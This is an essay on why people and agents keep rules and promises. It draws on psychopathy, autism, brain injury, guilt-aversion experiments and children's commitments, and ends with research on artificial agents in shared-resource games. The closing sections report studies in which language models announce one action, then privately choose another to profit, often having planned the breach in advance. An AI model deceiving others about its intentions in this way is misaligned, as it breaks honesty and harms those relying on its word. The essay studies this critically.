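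Psychopathy is the most popular test case. Clinicians usually diagnose it with an interview called the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. Some items concern coldness, manipulation and lack of remorse, and others concern impulsiveness, irresponsibility and antisocial behaviour. People can score highly partly because they have broken many rules, so we should expect high scorers to break rules. The more useful questions are whether they understand the rules and why they break them.

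### Hitting and talking in class

By the age of four, most children say that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking without raising a hand would be fine if the teacher dropped the rule. The psychologist Elliot Turiel used such questions from the 1970s onwards to separate moral judgements from judgements about convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* explains.

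In 1995 James Blair put similar questions to ten psychopathic and ten other offenders in British secure hospitals, all of whom had been charged with murder or manslaughter. The other offenders answered much as most adults do, but the psychopathic ones treated both kinds of rule alike. A popular explanation is that they lacked empathy. On this view, someone unmoved by a victim's distress has no reason not to hit except the rule.

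This explanation suggests that psychopathic offenders should accept hitting if the teacher permits it. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that the offenders Blair studied tended to make the opposite mistake and deny that permission could make any forbidden act acceptable. Blair suspected that they answered this way because they hoped for release and wanted to show how much they respected rules.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, tried to remove the incentive to look good by calling everything immoral. They told 109 prisoners in advance that half the acts on a list were wrong whatever the rules, and asked which ones. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did, but intelligence mattered a good deal, and those who scored higher on the checklist's emotional items did worse. The prisoners also knew how many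 moral wrongs to look for, a hint that daily life doesn't provide.

Even a real failure on this test might not matter much for the catch limit. The crews can raise the limit whenever they all agree to, so it is closer to the rule about raising hands. A skipper who mistakenly thought nobody could ever change the limit could still see that sixty crates is a breach.

Shaun Nichols used Turiel's findings against Gibbard's view that an act is wrong if guilt would make sense. Children pass the test by four, but developmental psychologists report that they don't understand guilt until about seven. Nichols argued that children therefore judge acts wrong before they can judge whether guilt is appropriate. Gibbard could reply that these children don't yet have the full concept of wrongness. The test can't rule that out, since psychologists and philosophers still disagree about whether it identifies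 moral judgements.

### Knowing without caring

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don’t care*, gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 men without convictions. Some dilemmas involved harm at a distance, such as diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Others involved hands-on harm, such as pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley. All three groups accepted distant harm more readily than hands-on harm, and their judgments did not differ significantly. The psychopathic men did seem less emotional, since a stressful task significantly raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol only in the other men.

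Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand morality but are not moved by it. Their study was too small to show that psychopaths and other people make the same moral judgements. A comparison of 14 people with 35 will usually detect a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations, but will often miss smaller ones. On eight of the eleven dilemmas in which hands-on harm would benefit others, the psychopathic men were on average the most willing group to do it, though chance could explain this. The men also answered the question "Would you do it?", which is about choice as much as judgement. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that people with strong psychopathic traits differ from others in their choices but not in their judgements.

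Larger samples do show a small difference. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, combined 23 studies of 4,376 people. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in moral dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning. Even the larger correlation explains less than 3 per cent of the variation between people. Many moral philosophers would also recommend the unusual choice, which was to sacrifice one person to save several.

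Trolley problems may also be the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that people can solve them by abstract reasoning, and reports that psychopathic traits did affect judgements about causing others distress. So people with these traits may understand most rules without fully understanding what is bad about frightening someone. Following a catch limit requires much less of that understanding than following a rule against bullying.

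### Psychopathic traits in the prisoner's dilemma

How people act when they can profit by cheating is better evidence for the motivational claim than their answers to trolley problems. In *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards*, Mokros, Menner and colleagues (2008) had psychopathic patients in high-security hospitals play against a computer. The patients defected more than healthy adults did, and earned more. However, defecting against a computer wrongs nobody, and the behavior is not specific to psychopathic patients. *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths*, by Noll, Endrass and colleagues, reported similarly low cooperation among professional bank traders.

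With human partners, coldness and impulsiveness seem to have different effects. In Rilling, Glenn and colleagues' *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy* (2007), 30 people played repeated rounds of a game in a brain scanner, and those with higher psychopathy scores defected more often. In Testori, Kempf and colleagues' *When Do Psychopathic Traits Affect Cooperative Behavior?*, 314 people played online. Players who scored high on disinhibition (poor impulse control) cooperated as often overall as other players, but were worse at keeping cooperation going from one round to the next.

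Coldness may make people more selective about whom they cooperate with. PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021) describes an experiment in which students talked face to face and then played a single prisoner's dilemma. Those who scored high on the callous side of psychopathy defected mainly against partners who had interrupted them a lot, or with whom they shared no friends, hobbies or hall of residence. As Hobbes's Foole would, they cooperated less with the partners they had least reason to think they would need again.

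This fits the theory of repeated games, in which selfish players do well to cooperate as long as they expect to keep dealing with each other. *Situational Affordances and Psychopathy*, a dissertation that includes a meta-analysis of economic games, found that psychopathy is associated with exploiting others, a strategy better suited to short encounters than to long ones. The results for convicted offenders are less consistent. *Social decision-making in highly psychopathic offenders* (Hauser, Hollerbach and Habermeyer, 2023), a review of 16 studies, found that they varied with the task and the psychopathic trait.

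On this evidence, a cold crew would probably keep the limit in clear weather and cheat in fog. The motivational claim predicts this, but Railton would too, because callous people by definition have little concern for others as well as little guilt. In Railton's terms their *w* is low, and an agent with a low *w* overfishes when nobody can retaliate, regardless of what it feels.

### Autism and the concern for reasons

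To separate the two views, we would need people who lack the feeling but follow the rules. In *Autism, empathy and moral agency* (2002), Jeanette Kennett took autistic people as an example and argued that their moral thinking supports Kant against Hume. *Psychopathy, Autism and Questions of Moral Agency* (Bollard 2013) summarizes the argument that psychopaths and autistic people both lack empathy, but only psychopaths are amoral, so a lack of empathy can't be what makes them amoral. On this account, autistic people have "reverence for reason" and psychopaths lack it. This is a concern to act on considerations that would hold for anyone in the same position.

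If this were right, a crew could stop at forty without any fellow feeling, just by seeing that the reasons it gives the others apply to itself. But the argument conflates two kinds of empathy, working out what others feel and responding to it emotionally. Psychopathic people can usually work out what others think and feel, and use it to manipulate them. Many autistic people find it harder to work this out, especially from hints and faces, but they respond once they know. Bollard describes an experiment in which parents pretended to hurt themselves with a toy hammer. Autistic children were less likely to notice, but those who did reacted emotionally, and offered comfort, as often as other children.

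In 2014, Elisabeth Aaltola drew the opposite conclusion to Kennett's. Psychopathic people have cognitive empathy but lack affective empathy, and they behave badly. Autistic people often have affective empathy and behave well even without fluent cognitive empathy. Aaltola therefore concluded that affective empathy is at the core of moral agency. Bollard similarly holds that affective empathy is part of what allows autistic people to act from reverence for reason.

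Later research has further weakened the old claim that autistic people lack empathy. About half of autistic people have alexithymia, difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions, compared with about one in twenty other people. In 2010 Geoffrey Bird and colleagues scanned people's brains while someone close to them received painful shocks. Weaker responses in a region involved in empathy were associated with alexithymia, not with autism. People with alexithymia still have emotions, so they aren't an example of people without emotions either.

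The sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, argued in 2012 that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people runs both ways, which he called the "double empathy problem". In an early experiment, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain. Chains of autistic people retained as much of the story as chains of non-autistic people, while mixed chains lost more. Crompton's team repeated the experiment with 311 people and reported in 2025 that mixed chains did as well as the others. It is therefore unsettled whether a mismatch between the two groups causes the misunderstanding, but neither experiment found that autistic people communicate poorly with each other.

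Victoria McGeer replied to Kennett in 2008 that reverence for reason is itself a passion. Some autistic people describe a strong need for the world to be orderly, work hard to find out what the rules are, and are upset when anyone breaks them. In McGeer's view, people can come to care about morality through sympathy, concern for their place in a group, or concern for order, and all three are affective. Her reply therefore does not depend on how much empathy autistic people have.

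Kennett could answer that the distress at disorder accompanies the concern for reasons and doesn't constitute it. The evidence doesn't settle this, because the people concerned have both the distress and the concern. Autism does show that someone can follow rules scrupulously without reading other people quickly, particularly when the rules are explicit, as "forty crates" is, and don't depend on interpreting anyone's expression.

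### When empathy breaks the rule

Jesse Prinz argued in 2011 that empathy isn't necessary for moral judgement or motivation. People condemn tax evasion and shoplifting from a large store, for instance, without picturing anyone's suffering. They also condemn wrongs done to themselves, where there is nobody else to empathise with. Prinz is still a sentimentalist, because he bases moral judgements on other emotions, such as anger and guilt.

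Empathy can also work against fair rules. In 1995 Daniel Batson and colleagues played students an interview with Sheri Summers, a fictional ten-year-old they believed was real. She had a terminal illness and was waiting for treatment from a charity. The students could move her up the waiting list, ahead of children who had waited longer or needed help more. About a third of those asked to stay objective moved her, compared with almost three-quarters of those asked to imagine how she felt.

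Hume knew that sympathy favours people close to us. Mackenzie (2010), in *Emotions, reflection and moral agency*, notes that Hume and Aristotle both thought moral agents must therefore reflect on their emotions and regulate them. A skipper who has just visited a hungry family may well land ten extra crates for them, at the expense of families nobody visited. Keeping to a limit that applies to everyone takes something besides empathy, such as guilt about breaking the agreement or a commitment to it.

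### Guilt after brain injury

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes, seems to reduce guilt. Patients often keep their intelligence but become tactless, unreliable or indifferent to others. Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt*, had six such patients play games in which they could share money, trust others with it or return what others had entrusted to them. The patients gave away and returned less than either healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

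Krajbich and colleagues fitted the choices to a model in which people dislike unequal outcomes. A player's utility is their own payoff, minus *α* times any amount by which they are behind, minus *β* times any amount by which they are ahead. They interpreted *α* as envy and *β* as guilt. With the fishing payoffs, overfishing while the partner holds back is worth 5 − 5*β*, so a player whose *β* is above 0.4 does better to keep to the limit and earn 3. The patients had an unusually low *β* but a normal *α*.

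The model measures choices, not feelings. A person might have a high *β* because being ahead makes them feel guilty, or because they were brought up to split things evenly and do so without feeling guilty. *β* also differs from guilt aversion, which depends on what a person thinks the other expects. Interpreting a low *β* as reduced guilt is reasonable in these patients because clinicians have independently observed that they show little guilt, but there were only six patients.

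*The role of social cognition in decision making* reviews earlier work in which patients with this damage rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game more often than other people. If the injury simply dulled emotion, they should have taken the money. They may be unable to restrain their anger, or they may be able to feel anger at others without feeling guilt about themselves. In the second case, fishing crews with this damage would punish anyone who cheated them but would feel no remorse about cheating others.

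In *Investment and repayment in a trust game after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, patients entrusted more money to strangers than other people did, though they took ordinary risks in a gamble with no partner. Healthy people were warier of a person than of a computer, as if betrayal would be worse than bad luck, but the patients made no such distinction. So besides making people selfish, damage to this area can make them easier to exploit.

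### Feeling, self-control and concern

A skipper with a brain injury who takes sixty crates may do so because he feels no guilt, because he fails to think about next season, or because he sees the fish and can't stop himself. A sentimentalist will cite the lack of guilt, and a defender of the rival view will cite the lack of foresight or self-control. Both views predict that he will cheat, so his cheating doesn't tell us which is right.

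The patients in the trust game scored like other people on standard tests of planning and memory, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But people with this kind of injury often pass such tests and still ruin their finances, so the tests may not detect the problem.

The best evidence on psychopathy is *Executive functions in psychopathy* (Burghart, Schmidt and Mier, 2024), a meta-analysis of 50 studies and 5,694 people. Executive functions are abilities such as planning, holding back a response and keeping things in mind. People high in psychopathy were slightly worse at them overall, by 0.23 standard deviations. The table shows the results separately for the cold, manipulative traits and the impulsive, antisocial ones, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean worse performance.

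| | All executive functions | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Cold and manipulative traits, all measures | −0.06 | −0.12 |
| Impulsive and antisocial traits, all measures | −0.25 | −0.44 |
| Cold and manipulative traits, checklist-type measures only | −0.18 | −0.39 |
| Impulsive and antisocial traits, checklist-type measures only | −0.23 | −0.52 |

The top two rows suggest that people can be cold without planning badly. This partly reflects questionnaires that count boldness as a psychopathic trait, although boldness isn't a lack of guilt and bold people did as well as others or better. In the bottom two rows, which use measures like the clinical checklist, cold people do plan badly, though the planning figures there come from only three studies. Burghart and colleagues also left out tasks with rewards and punishments, and stopping at forty crates with a buyer waiting is such a task.

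Brain imaging has not shown psychopathy and prefrontal injury to be the same problem, as researchers once hoped it would. *Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 studies and found no significant link between psychopathy and the medial frontal cortex in 85.4 per cent of 1,573 tests. Small studies can miss real effects, so this doesn't prove that there is no link, but it is a poor basis for treating psychopaths as though they had a brain injury.

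The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who worked on that review, goes further in *Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025). He argues that psychopathic offenders do not differ meaningfully in their psychology from other offenders, and that courts should stop using the diagnosis. If he is right, the diagnosis doesn't pick out people without guilt or empathy. Sentimentalists then couldn't attribute psychopaths' crimes to missing emotions, and their opponents couldn't cite psychopaths' sound moral judgements as proof that emotions are unnecessary.

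### What a clean test would need

Researchers would have to measure guilt, self-control and concern for others separately, without inferring guilt from how people play the game. They could ask participants how guilty they feel and record their bodily reactions after the participants accidentally harm someone. They would then compare people who feel little guilt but have normal self-control and concern for others with people who feel guilt readily but have poor self-control. The first group may be hard to find, since people who care about others usually feel bad about wronging them.

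The participants would also need to make an agreement and have a real chance to break it unseen. For example, pairs could agree to report their private die rolls honestly, with a higher report giving a player more from a shared pot. Nobody could tell whether a particular player lied, but honest reports average 3.5, so a group average of 4.5 would show that some players had.

The rival view predicts that reports from people with little guilt will stay near 3.5 on average if they made the agreement sincerely, while the motivational claim predicts that their reports will gradually rise. If the impulsive group and the group with little guilt fail for different reasons, a delay before reporting or a reminder of the agreement should help the impulsive group more. The researchers could also tell players afterwards that some reports must have been false, and see who owns up or returns money. A player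 who stays honest only out of habit might do neither.

Even this test would leave out how the participants learned to keep agreements. Someone who loses the capacity for guilt at forty has already had decades of experience with it. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were sixteen months old. Both lied, stole and showed little remorse, and unlike most people injured as adults, they also reasoned poorly about moral problems. This might mean that children need feelings to learn norms. But both were also bad at learning from the consequences of their choices, so even these cases don't separate the effects of missing feelings from those of poor foresight.

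## Why people keep promises: the experiments

Brain injuries and personality disorders affect several capacities at once, but in an economic game an experimenter can change just one feature of the situation. Economists have used such games to find out why people keep promises that nobody can enforce.

One explanation is guilt aversion, which means that people keep promises because they would feel guilty if they fell short of what they believe the other person expects. The other is a commitment preference, which means that people dislike breaking their word, whatever anyone expects of them.

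### What each explanation predicts

Suppose a skipper has promised to share a catch. Let *E* be what the skipper thinks the partner expects to receive, and *x* what the partner will get if the skipper breaks the promise. Breaking it then has a different cost under each explanation:

- Guilt aversion: *g* × (*E* − *x*), or nothing if *x* is at least *E*.
- Commitment preference: *k*.

Here *g* is the skipper's guilt per unit of disappointment, and *k* is fixed. If breaking the promise gains the skipper 4 and leaves a partner who expected 10 with nothing, the skipper's guilt is 10*g*, which is enough to deter the skipper if *g* is above 0.4.

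| The partner expects | Guilt deters if *g* is above | Commitment deters if *k* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | never | 4 |

Guilt aversion can make distrust self-fulfilling. A skipper with a *g* of 0.6 keeps the promise only if the partner thinks the chance of receiving the 10 is more than two-thirds. If the other crews assume that everyone cheats in fog, a guilt-averse crew disappoints nobody by taking sixty crates, but a crew with a high enough *k* still goes home.

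### Messages before a trust game

In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Charness and Dufwenberg tested guilt aversion with 230 pairs of participants at a Californian university. In the basic game, player A can stay out, in which case each player gets $5, or trust player B. If A trusts B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die, which gives A $12, or nothing if it lands on one. Rolling gives A $10 on average, so the average payoffs match those in the worked case. The die also gives B some cover, as fog does for a crew, because an A who gets nothing can't tell whether B cheated or the roll was unlucky.

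Without messages, 44 per cent of Bs chose to roll. When B could first write to A, 67 per cent did. In a version where staying out paid each player $7, messages raised the share who rolled from 25 to 49 per cent. Across both versions, when B could write to A, 79 per cent of Bs who promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who made no promise.

Charness and Dufwenberg also asked the Bs to guess how likely the trusting As had thought Bs were to roll. In the $5 version with messages, Bs who rolled guessed 73 per cent on average, and Bs who didn't guessed 45 per cent. Guilt aversion predicts this difference, but people who already intend to roll may assume that others expect it of them. A promise also commits the speaker and raises the partner's expectations at the same time, so the experiment couldn't separate *g* from *k*.

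One of Charness and Dufwenberg's arguments against a fixed aversion to lying was that poker players bluff without guilt because nobody expects them to be truthful. But poker players have also agreed to a game that allows bluffing, so they may feel no guilt because they aren't breaking their word.

People might also keep promises to impress the experimenter. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a double-blind replication of the experiment, designed to rule this out. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

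### Switching partners

Vanberg (2008), in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, found a way to separate the two explanations. In Jena, 192 students exchanged messages in pairs before they knew which of them would decide. The computer then gave one member of each pair the choice between keeping €14 and rolling, with the same payoffs as before but in euros. In half the pairs, it also replaced the decider's partner with a stranger who had exchanged messages with somebody else. The stranger didn't know about the switch, but the decider did and could read the stranger's earlier conversation.

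A stranger who had received a promise from someone else expected about as much as the original partner did, but the decider had promised that stranger nothing. If only expectations matter, deciders should treat the two alike. Deciders who had promised to roll did so 73 per cent of the time for the person they had promised, but only 54 per cent for a stranger with a promise from someone else.

Whether the stranger had received a promise also made almost no difference. Deciders who had made a promise themselves rolled for 54 per cent of strangers who had received one and 52 per cent of those who had not, although they realised that the first group expected more. Vanberg concluded that people prefer to keep their word for its own sake.

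### Changing what the partner expects

Vanberg varied partners' expectations only when the decider had made them no promise. In *Promises and expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied the expectations of partners who had received a promise from the decider. They had 280 students in Los Angeles play a trust game in which the decider first wrote to the partner. If the partner agreed to play, one of two random devices determined whether the decider could pay anything. The reliable device allowed payment five times in six, and the unreliable one only once in six. Both players knew which device was in use, but only the decider knew whether payment was possible.

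A decider who could pay the full $12 might have a partner with reason to expect as much as $10 under the reliable device, but at most $2 under the unreliable one. Deciders who had made a promise paid an average of $7.08 under the reliable device and $6.48 under the unreliable one. Among deciders who hadn't promised, the device made no significant difference. Ederer and Stremitzer proposed "conditional guilt aversion", the theory that other people's expectations influence us only if we have supported them with a promise.

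The 60-cent difference is evidence for *g*, but the $6.48 is harder to explain by guilt aversion. The smallest payment that would have met an expectation of $2 was $3, so anyone trying only to avoid disappointing the partner should have given $3. Fairness probably explains much of the rest, because deciders who made no promise still gave about $4.56 on average. A commitment preference may explain some of it too, although people who make promises may also be more generous to begin with.

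Stringhi (2026), in *Guilt and Fairness*, tested guilt against fairness in a trust game without promises, played by 128 students. One player decided whether to keep €11 and leave the trusting player with nothing, or to share. In one version, sharing gave both players €8. In the other, it gave the decider €8 and the trusting player €16. A trusting player who expects €16 would be more disappointed to get nothing, so guilt aversion predicts more sharing in the second version. Instead, sharing fell from 44 to 20 per cent. When no promise had been made, deciders apparently minded ending up behind more than they minded disappointing the other player.

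### One-sided promises and agreements

*Promises and Partner-Switch* (Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and Papa, 2021) used Vanberg's switching method in the original trust game, where only B writes. Among 226 students in Rome, Bs who had promised to roll did so 74 per cent of the time for the person they had promised and 70 per cent of the time for a new partner who had received someone else's promise, a difference that chance could easily explain. The figure fell to 59 per cent for a new partner who had received no promise. These results supported expectations rather than commitment, the reverse of what Vanberg had found.

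Di Bartolomeo and colleagues suggest that the two experiments tested different things. In Vanberg's game, either player might end up deciding and both wrote messages, so they could agree that each would roll if chosen. In the trust game, only B makes a promise. People may honour agreements because they agreed to them, but keep one-sided promises because somebody is counting on them. The students in Jena and Rome may also have had different norms. Ruling that out would require running both designs in the same place.

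Experiments with pre-written promises provide some support for the distinction. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) let one player send only a pre-written promise, and people behaved much as they did when no messages were possible. *Promises, image concerns, and excuses* (2025) also used pre-written messages, but the first player's promise was conditional on the other making the same one. In the version where nobody could hide a selfish choice, these messages raised the share of generous choices from 21 to 59 per cent. If the words "I promise" carried a fixed *k*, the one-sided promise should have changed behaviour too. The games differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive.

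If the distinction holds, the catch limit counts as an agreement, because each crew gave its word in return for the others'. Based on Gilbert's theory of joint commitment, we would expect people to treat such an exchange as binding.

Someone who relies on a one-sided promise can also end up worse off than if nobody had made it. In the original trust game, an A who trusts a cheat gets nothing, but would have had $5 by staying out. Sengupta and Vanberg (2023) call this loss reliance damage in *Promise keeping and reliance damage*, and report evidence that it affects whether people keep promises. Their results are consistent with people wanting to avoid causing the other person regret. This motive is a concern about someone else's feelings, so it would give less reason to keep promises in a fleet where nobody could feel regret.

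### Keeping a promise when cheating is deniable

*Promises, image concerns, and excuses* reports the experiment most similar to the case of the crew in the fog. It had 254 participants, most of whom chose between keeping £10 while a partner got nothing and receiving £6 each. They had to finish a simple counting task before they could choose, and if time ran out, the computer chose for them at random. Some players had far more time than they needed, so a selfish result revealed that they had chosen it. Others knew that time could run out at any moment, so a player who cheated could let the partner blame the computer.

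Among players who had made a promise, 24 per cent broke it when they couldn't hide doing so, and 51 per cent broke it when they could. Much promise-keeping therefore depends on what others will think. Still, 22 of the 45 people who could have hidden a broken promise kept their word, whereas only 19 per cent of players chose to share when they could hide their choice but no messages were sent.

People also keep promises outside the laboratory when breaking them has no foreseeable penalty. In the first of two experiments in *Promises on the go* (2023), students at a German cafeteria received €4 and promised to pay back at least half. Sixty-three per cent of them did, compared with 22 per cent of a group who simply chose whether to return money.

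### Could a commitment preference be an emotion?

Even if *k* explains the results better than guilt aversion does, people may still keep promises because of a feeling. Vanberg warned that they may do so to avoid a bad feeling that "we might as well refer to as guilt". On this reading, the two explanations disagree only about what triggers guilt. Guilt aversion attributes it to disappointing someone, and the commitment explanation attributes it to breaking one's word. The games can't show whether *k* is a feeling, because a skipper whose *k* is a pang of conscience would make the same choices in all of them as an autopilot whose *k* is a line of code.

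*Self-Enforcing Commitment* offers an explanation of *k* that doesn't mention emotion. It proposes that keeping a promise is the default, and that breaking one takes mental effort. In a trust game with 514 British adults, some players knew they would then take a memory test with a $20 bonus, and others knew the bonus would be $1. The odds of breaking a promise were 38 per cent lower in the $20 group, as if players were saving their concentration. An agent without emotions could have a similar default. But guilt also takes up attention, so the players may have wanted to avoid taking a valuable test while feeling guilty.

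In 2009 Thomas Baumgartner and colleagues scanned people's brains as they kept or broke promises. Breaking a promise was accompanied by more activity in areas involved in self-control and in the amygdala, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of emotional conflict. The amygdala also responds to many other things, so the scans don't show that a feeling kept the promise-keepers from breaking their word.

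### Making people feel guilty

A more direct approach is to induce guilt and see what people do. In a 2003 experiment by Timothy Ketelaar and Wing Tung Au, people played a repeated bargaining game, and partway through, some of them wrote about a time they had felt guilty. Among those who had been uncooperative until then, the people who wrote about guilt went on to cooperate more than those who didn't. In a second experiment, people made offers in an ultimatum game and returned a week later to play again. More than 90 per cent of those who had felt guilty about a selfish offer now made a generous one, compared with fewer than a quarter of those who hadn't felt guilty. This second result is weaker evidence about causes, because the experimenters didn't choose who felt guilty.

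Ilona de Hooge and colleagues reported in 2007 that induced guilt led people who usually put their own interests first to give more, but had no such effect on people already inclined to cooperate. Guilt therefore seems to raise cooperation mainly among people who aren't already cooperative for some other reason.

All these games had two players. In 2011 de Hooge and colleagues added a third person and had participants divide resources among themselves, someone they had wronged and someone uninvolved. Participants who felt guilty gave the victim more, but they took it from the uninvolved person's share rather than their own. A skipper who has torn a neighbour's nets might similarly make amends by telling only that neighbour about a shoal that the fleet had agreed to share. Guilt of this kind repairs a relationship with one victim, but keeping a limit among four crews also requires some regard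 for the crews a skipper hasn't wronged.

### Children's commitments and children's guilt

If children kept commitments years before they showed guilt, that would count against the historical claim that nobody could learn a norm without emotions. In a 2009 study of commitment by Maria Gräfenhain and colleagues, an adult either agreed with a child to play a game together or joined in uninvited, and later stopped playing. Three-year-olds tried to bring the adult back, or waited for her to start again, more often if she had agreed to play. Two-year-olds reacted the same way whether or not she had agreed.

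In a second study, the experimenters tempted three- and four-year-olds away from a game. Children who had agreed to play were more likely to acknowledge that they were leaving, for instance by looking at the adult or handing over the toy. Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues found in 2017 that three- and five-year-olds kept at a cleaning task longer if they had promised to.

In a 2016 study, Amrisha Vaish, Malinda Carpenter and Michael Tomasello tested 126 two- and three-year-olds for guilt. They varied whether the child or someone else caused an accident, and whether the accident harmed anyone. Two-year-olds did more to repair the damage when it harmed someone, no matter who had caused it, which suggests sympathy. Three-year-olds made the most effort to repair the damage when they had caused the harm themselves. Vaish and colleagues attributed the extra effort to guilt, since sympathy and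 general tidiness would have had the same effect in the other conditions.

So children show both a grasp of joint commitments and guilt-like repair at about three, and neither clearly comes first. Sympathy comes earlier than both, which fits the historical claim, but an earlier ability need not cause a later one. The repair study identified guilt by what triggers it and what it makes people do, so strictly it is evidence of functional guilt and doesn't establish what the children felt.

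Children take longer to understand guilt in others. In a 2011 study by Vaish and colleagues, five-year-olds preferred a wrongdoer who looked remorseful to one who didn't, while four-year-olds drew the distinction only if the wrongdoer apologised. This matters for Nichols's argument that children judge acts wrong before they understand guilt, because they may already be acting on guilt at three, long before they can explain it.

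### The sense of commitment

People often feel bound without having promised or agreed to anything. Suppose one skipper has got into the habit of following another through a difficult channel every morning. The skipper in front may feel uneasy about leaving early without telling the other. In *The Sense of Commitment* (2016), John Michael, Natalie Sebanz and Günther Knoblich set out minimal conditions for this feeling. One person wants some outcome, a second person's contribution is crucial to it, and the second is motivated to contribute because the first seems to be relying on that contribution. Unlike a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense, this feeling comes in degrees and doesn't require anyone to openly express readiness.

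Michael, Luca Tummolini and others trace the motive to coordination in *I Know I Should* (2025), a symposium by Leibo, Levine and colleagues. Partners who coordinate must adapt to what they expect of each other. This makes their expectations obvious, and each then wants to avoid disappointing the other. This motive is close to guilt aversion, but it arises without the promise that Ederer and Stremitzer thought was needed. Perhaps acting together can make people feel responsible for a partner's expectations, as a promise does.

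Marcell Székely and John Michael tested how a partner's effort affects the feeling of commitment. Participants played a video game with a partner, and the game gradually became more boring. They kept playing for longer if they thought the partner had worked hard to make the round possible. In 2019 Székely, Michael and colleagues repeated this with people who believed their partner was a humanoid robot connected over the internet. They too kept playing for longer when they saw what they took to be signs of the robot's effort.

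Guilt aversion depends on what a person believes the partner expects, so a machine can benefit from it even if it only seems to be counting on that person. But the experiment examined only the human partner's sense of commitment. It didn't test whether a robot would keep playing a boring game because a person was relying on it.

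## How artificial agents cooperate and follow norms

An engineer can rewrite an artificial agent's motives, which nobody can do to a person. The first useful results came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and repeats the ones that earn reward. From about 2017, researchers at DeepMind put groups of such agents into simple games with a shared resource, such as an orchard where apples grow back only near other apples. Agents that earned reward only for their own apples stripped the orchard bare. In 2018 Edward Hughes, Joel Leibo and colleagues changed the reward so that unequal earnings also counted against an agent, and groups of these agents kept the orchard going. Railton's argument relies on the possibility that concern for others can be part of a value function.

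Researchers later tested language models, which learn by predicting text, in these games. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti, Zhijing Jin and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake. The lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles each month up to that limit, so together they can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely. Most models fished the lake out, and even the best model sustained the shared resource in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The models did better when the prompt included a reminder of what would happen if everyone took too much. The models of 2024 were far weaker than today's, so some of these failures may have been due to poor arithmetic.

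### Agreeing on a name

Language models can settle on a convention without anyone proposing it. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, tested groups of 24 to 200 agents. In each round, two agents picked names from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds and had no information about the wider group, yet whole groups came to use a single name.

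Groups also favoured some names over others, even where single agents with no history showed no preference, so the bias came from the agents' interactions. The results held in models not yet trained to act as assistants.

This is close to what Lewis meant by a convention, and it doesn't require guilt, because an agent gains nothing by picking a name its partner won't pick. But it falls short of a norm. An agent that failed to match lost points and went on to the next round, and the experiment didn't test whether agents would treat a different choice as a mistake that others could complain about.

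### Announcing one catch and taking another

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used six one-round games to test what nine models do when they can profit by going back on their word. The players announced what they would do, and each model read all the announcements before choosing privately. In the fishery game, for example, each fisher takes between 0 and 5 fish, and if the total is more than three per fisher, the lake collapses and everyone gets nothing. Across all the games, models departed from their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases, and the averages for individual models ranged from 29 to 68 per cent.

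These figures overstate the cheating. In the fishery, models often took fewer fish than they had announced in order to save the lake, which wouldn't breach a catch limit. Taking more than announced also doesn't always hurt the others. If five fishers announce two fish each and one takes five, the total is 13, below the limit of 15, so the others still get everything they expected. When a model could profit at the group's expense, it did so in 38.4 per cent of cases on average.

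The models also had little reason to treat the announcements as binding. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements and instructed the model to maximise its payout. Their prompt described the action as "announced", not promised, and on Pettit's account a speaker who has only announced an intention can still plead a change of mind. A model that broke its announcement may have been following its instructions.

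In a later experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (*When Agents Lie*, 2026) let models make their own announcements. Groups of five played for ten rounds, and in each round the agents wrote a private plan, announced an action and then acted. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 kept every announcement in a game that rewards joint effort, but broke 62 per cent in a game where somebody has to volunteer for an unrewarded task. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick broke 10 per cent in the fishery game and 99 per cent in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. Where models broke their announcements most often, they had usually planned to do so before making them.

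A game about splitting a restaurant bill shows that agents can cooperate without keeping their word. If all five diners order the cheap dish, each earns 3, and if all order the expensive one, each earns 2. But each diner earns more by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick both broke their word nearly every time in this game. The GPT-5.2 agents announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and earned 2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but cooperated by ordering the cheap one, and earned almost 3 each.

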